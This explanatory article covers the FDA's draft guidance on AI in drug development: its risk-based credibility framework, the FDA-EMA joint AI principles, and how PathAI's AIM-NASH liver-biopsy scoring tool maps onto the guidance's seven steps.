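**Real-world data analysis** uses data from outside trials, such as health records, insurance claims and patient registries. A model could read doctors' notes to find out when untreated kidney patients started dialysis, which would give a company a comparison group. Hussein Ezzeldin, a policy adviser at CDER, told the June conference that AI is good at finding patterns in such data but bad at finding rare events. That is a serious limitation in searches for rare side effects. Applications for approval that included real-world evidence, with or without AI, rose from four in fiscal year 2023 to ten in 2025.

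The FDA's draft guidance includes an example of AI used to monitor manufacturing. In a factory that fills vials with an injectable drug, cameras photograph every vial, and a model checks whether each contains the right amount.

Some of these uses, especially selecting patients and choosing doses, could raise a drug's chance of passing Phase II. But large drug companies can use the same methods, and a count of submissions doesn't show whether the methods worked.

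### What the FDA asks of a model

The draft guidance, published in January 2025, was the FDA's first on AI in drug development. It covers models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and any office work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patients' safety or the reliability of a study.

An AI-native biotech can therefore seek approval for a molecule designed entirely by AI without having to show that its design software is reliable. That seems reasonable, because trials test the molecule itself. If the software is bad, its molecules will fail whether or not the FDA has examined the code. A model that selects patients or measures an endpoint needs more scrutiny, because its errors can make a useless drug look effective.

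The FDA wants companies to show that a model is credible, meaning that there is evidence for trusting it in a particular "context of use". The context of use is the model's specific role, including what other evidence people will use alongside it. A model accurate enough for suggesting which patients need an extra blood test may not be accurate enough for deciding who can leave the hospital.

How much evidence the company needs depends on the model risk, which combines the model's influence (how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours in the hospital after each dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model's influence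 is high because no one checks its decision, and the consequence is high because a mistake could kill someone, so the overall risk is high.

Drug B is the injectable drug in the vials. The wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But workers also measure a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. A company can thus reduce the model risk by adding an independent check, without improving the model.

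The FDA does not seem to have finalized the guidance. Its website still lists the document as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* reports that it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. Saha said companies had asked "loud and clear" for practical examples. The draft's two examples stop after the third of its seven steps, because the FDA considers the later steps too dependent on each project's details.

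Staff turnover may also have slowed the work. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority. Even a final version would only contain recommendations, and companies could use another approach that satisfied the law.

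### Principles shared with Europe

On January 14, 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued ten principles for using AI in drug development. The agencies ask companies to match their precautions to the risk, keep checking a model throughout a product's life and follow current technical standards (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the principles are not formal guidance, though the agencies intend them as a foundation for it.

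The principles apply to evidence from laboratory and animal studies, human trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. They are too general for a company to use them to judge whether a given model is good enough. They are probably most useful for making the two agencies less likely to develop conflicting rules, which matters because companies often use the same trials to seek approval from both.

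### AIM-NASH through the seven steps

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH) is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. In trials of new treatments, pathologists score liver biopsies to decide who can enroll and whether the drug has worked. They often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier scores. The Boston company PathAI developed AIM-NASH to make the scoring more consistent.

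Both agencies have qualified AIM-NASH, so drug companies can use it for its agreed purpose without proving each time that it works. The EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion on February 27, 2025. The FDA (2025) followed on December 8 and called AIM-NASH the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. PathAI had started the process long before the draft guidance existed, so the table only illustrates how the FDA's seven steps would apply to AIM-NASH.

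| Step in the FDA's guidance | Applied to AIM-NASH |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | How severe are the fat, inflammation, cell damage and scarring in this biopsy? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The tool helps one pathologist score biopsies in Phase II and III trials of MASH drugs |
| 3. Assess the model risk | Probably medium or high, since the scores can decide a trial but a pathologist checks them |
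| 4. Plan how to test the model | Compare its scores with those of a panel of pathologists, using pass marks set in advance |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Test the model on new biopsies, lock it, then test it with pathologists |
| 6. Document the results | Better than individual pathologists on two features, and not meaningfully worse on the other two |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | The EMA and the FDA both accept it for the agreed use |

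The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets a narrow context of use for the tool. The pathologist first checks that the sample is usable, then accepts or rejects each of the tool's scores. The laboratory has to scan the slides with one particular model of scanner, because images from another machine might differ enough to cause scoring errors.

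Step 3 requires judgment. The consequence is high because wrong scores could lead a company to abandon a good drug or regulators to approve a useless one. The pathologist's review reduces the model's influence, but perhaps not by much if a busy pathologist tends to accept the model's scores. The FDA's guidance addresses this by asking companies to test how people perform when using the model, as well as how the model performs alone.

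For step 4, a company must describe how it built the model and what data it used. PathAI trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials, according to the EMA. One neural network marks features such as fat and scar tissue in the image. A second, trained on scores from ten liver specialists, converts the pattern of those features into scores.

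The company also needs test data that the model has never seen, and a standard to compare it with. In most of PathAI's tests, the standard was the score that two pathologists agreed on, with a third settling any disagreement. PathAI measured how closely the tool matched this standard with a statistic called weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed disagreement}}{\text{average disagreement expected by chance}}$$

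A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Scarring is scored from 0 to 4, and a two-stage difference counts twice as much as a one-stage difference. Suppose the tool's scores differ from the panel's by 0.4 stages on average. If random matching would give an average difference of 1.2 stages, kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67.

In step 5, PathAI tested the model on two sets of biopsies held out of training. Once the model passed, the company locked it so that nobody could adjust it to suit later results. The final study tested the tool as pathologists would use it in a trial.

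Under step 6, the company reports the results and any departures from its plan. AIM-NASH matched the panel better than individual pathologists did on inflammation and on ballooning, a kind of swelling in damaged liver cells. Pathologists disagree most on these two features. On fat and scarring, the tool was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The FDA more modestly says that pathologists using the tool agreed with the expert consensus about as well as pathologists working alone.

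These results show that AIM-NASH is consistent, but not that its scores predict which patients will develop liver failure, because PathAI trained and tested it against pathologists' opinions. If pathologists as a group overrate some feature of a biopsy, the tool will probably overrate it too.

If a model falls short in step 7, the company can combine it with other evidence, train or test it further, add safeguards, change the method, or give the model a smaller role. AIM-NASH passed, but the EMA's opinion covers only the locked version. PathAI may have to requalify the tool if it makes a major change, such as adding a lot of new training data. This protects trials from software that changes partway through, but it also discourages improvements. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020, almost six years before the agency qualified it, and image-reading AI improved a lot in that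 time.

PathAI's *A New Path Forward* explains that companies can use the tool to enroll patients and to measure endpoints for accelerated approval, in which the FDA approves a drug early based on a marker that probably predicts a benefit. The EMA expects more consistent scores to give clearer results with fewer patients. For example, if disagreement between readers caused 30% of the variance in patients' results and the tool removed half of that, a trial would need about 15% fewer patients for the same statistical power.

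That could help an effective drug get through Phase II, especially at a company that can only afford a small trial. But any company can use AIM-NASH, so it should help conventional drug companies as much as AI-native biotechs.
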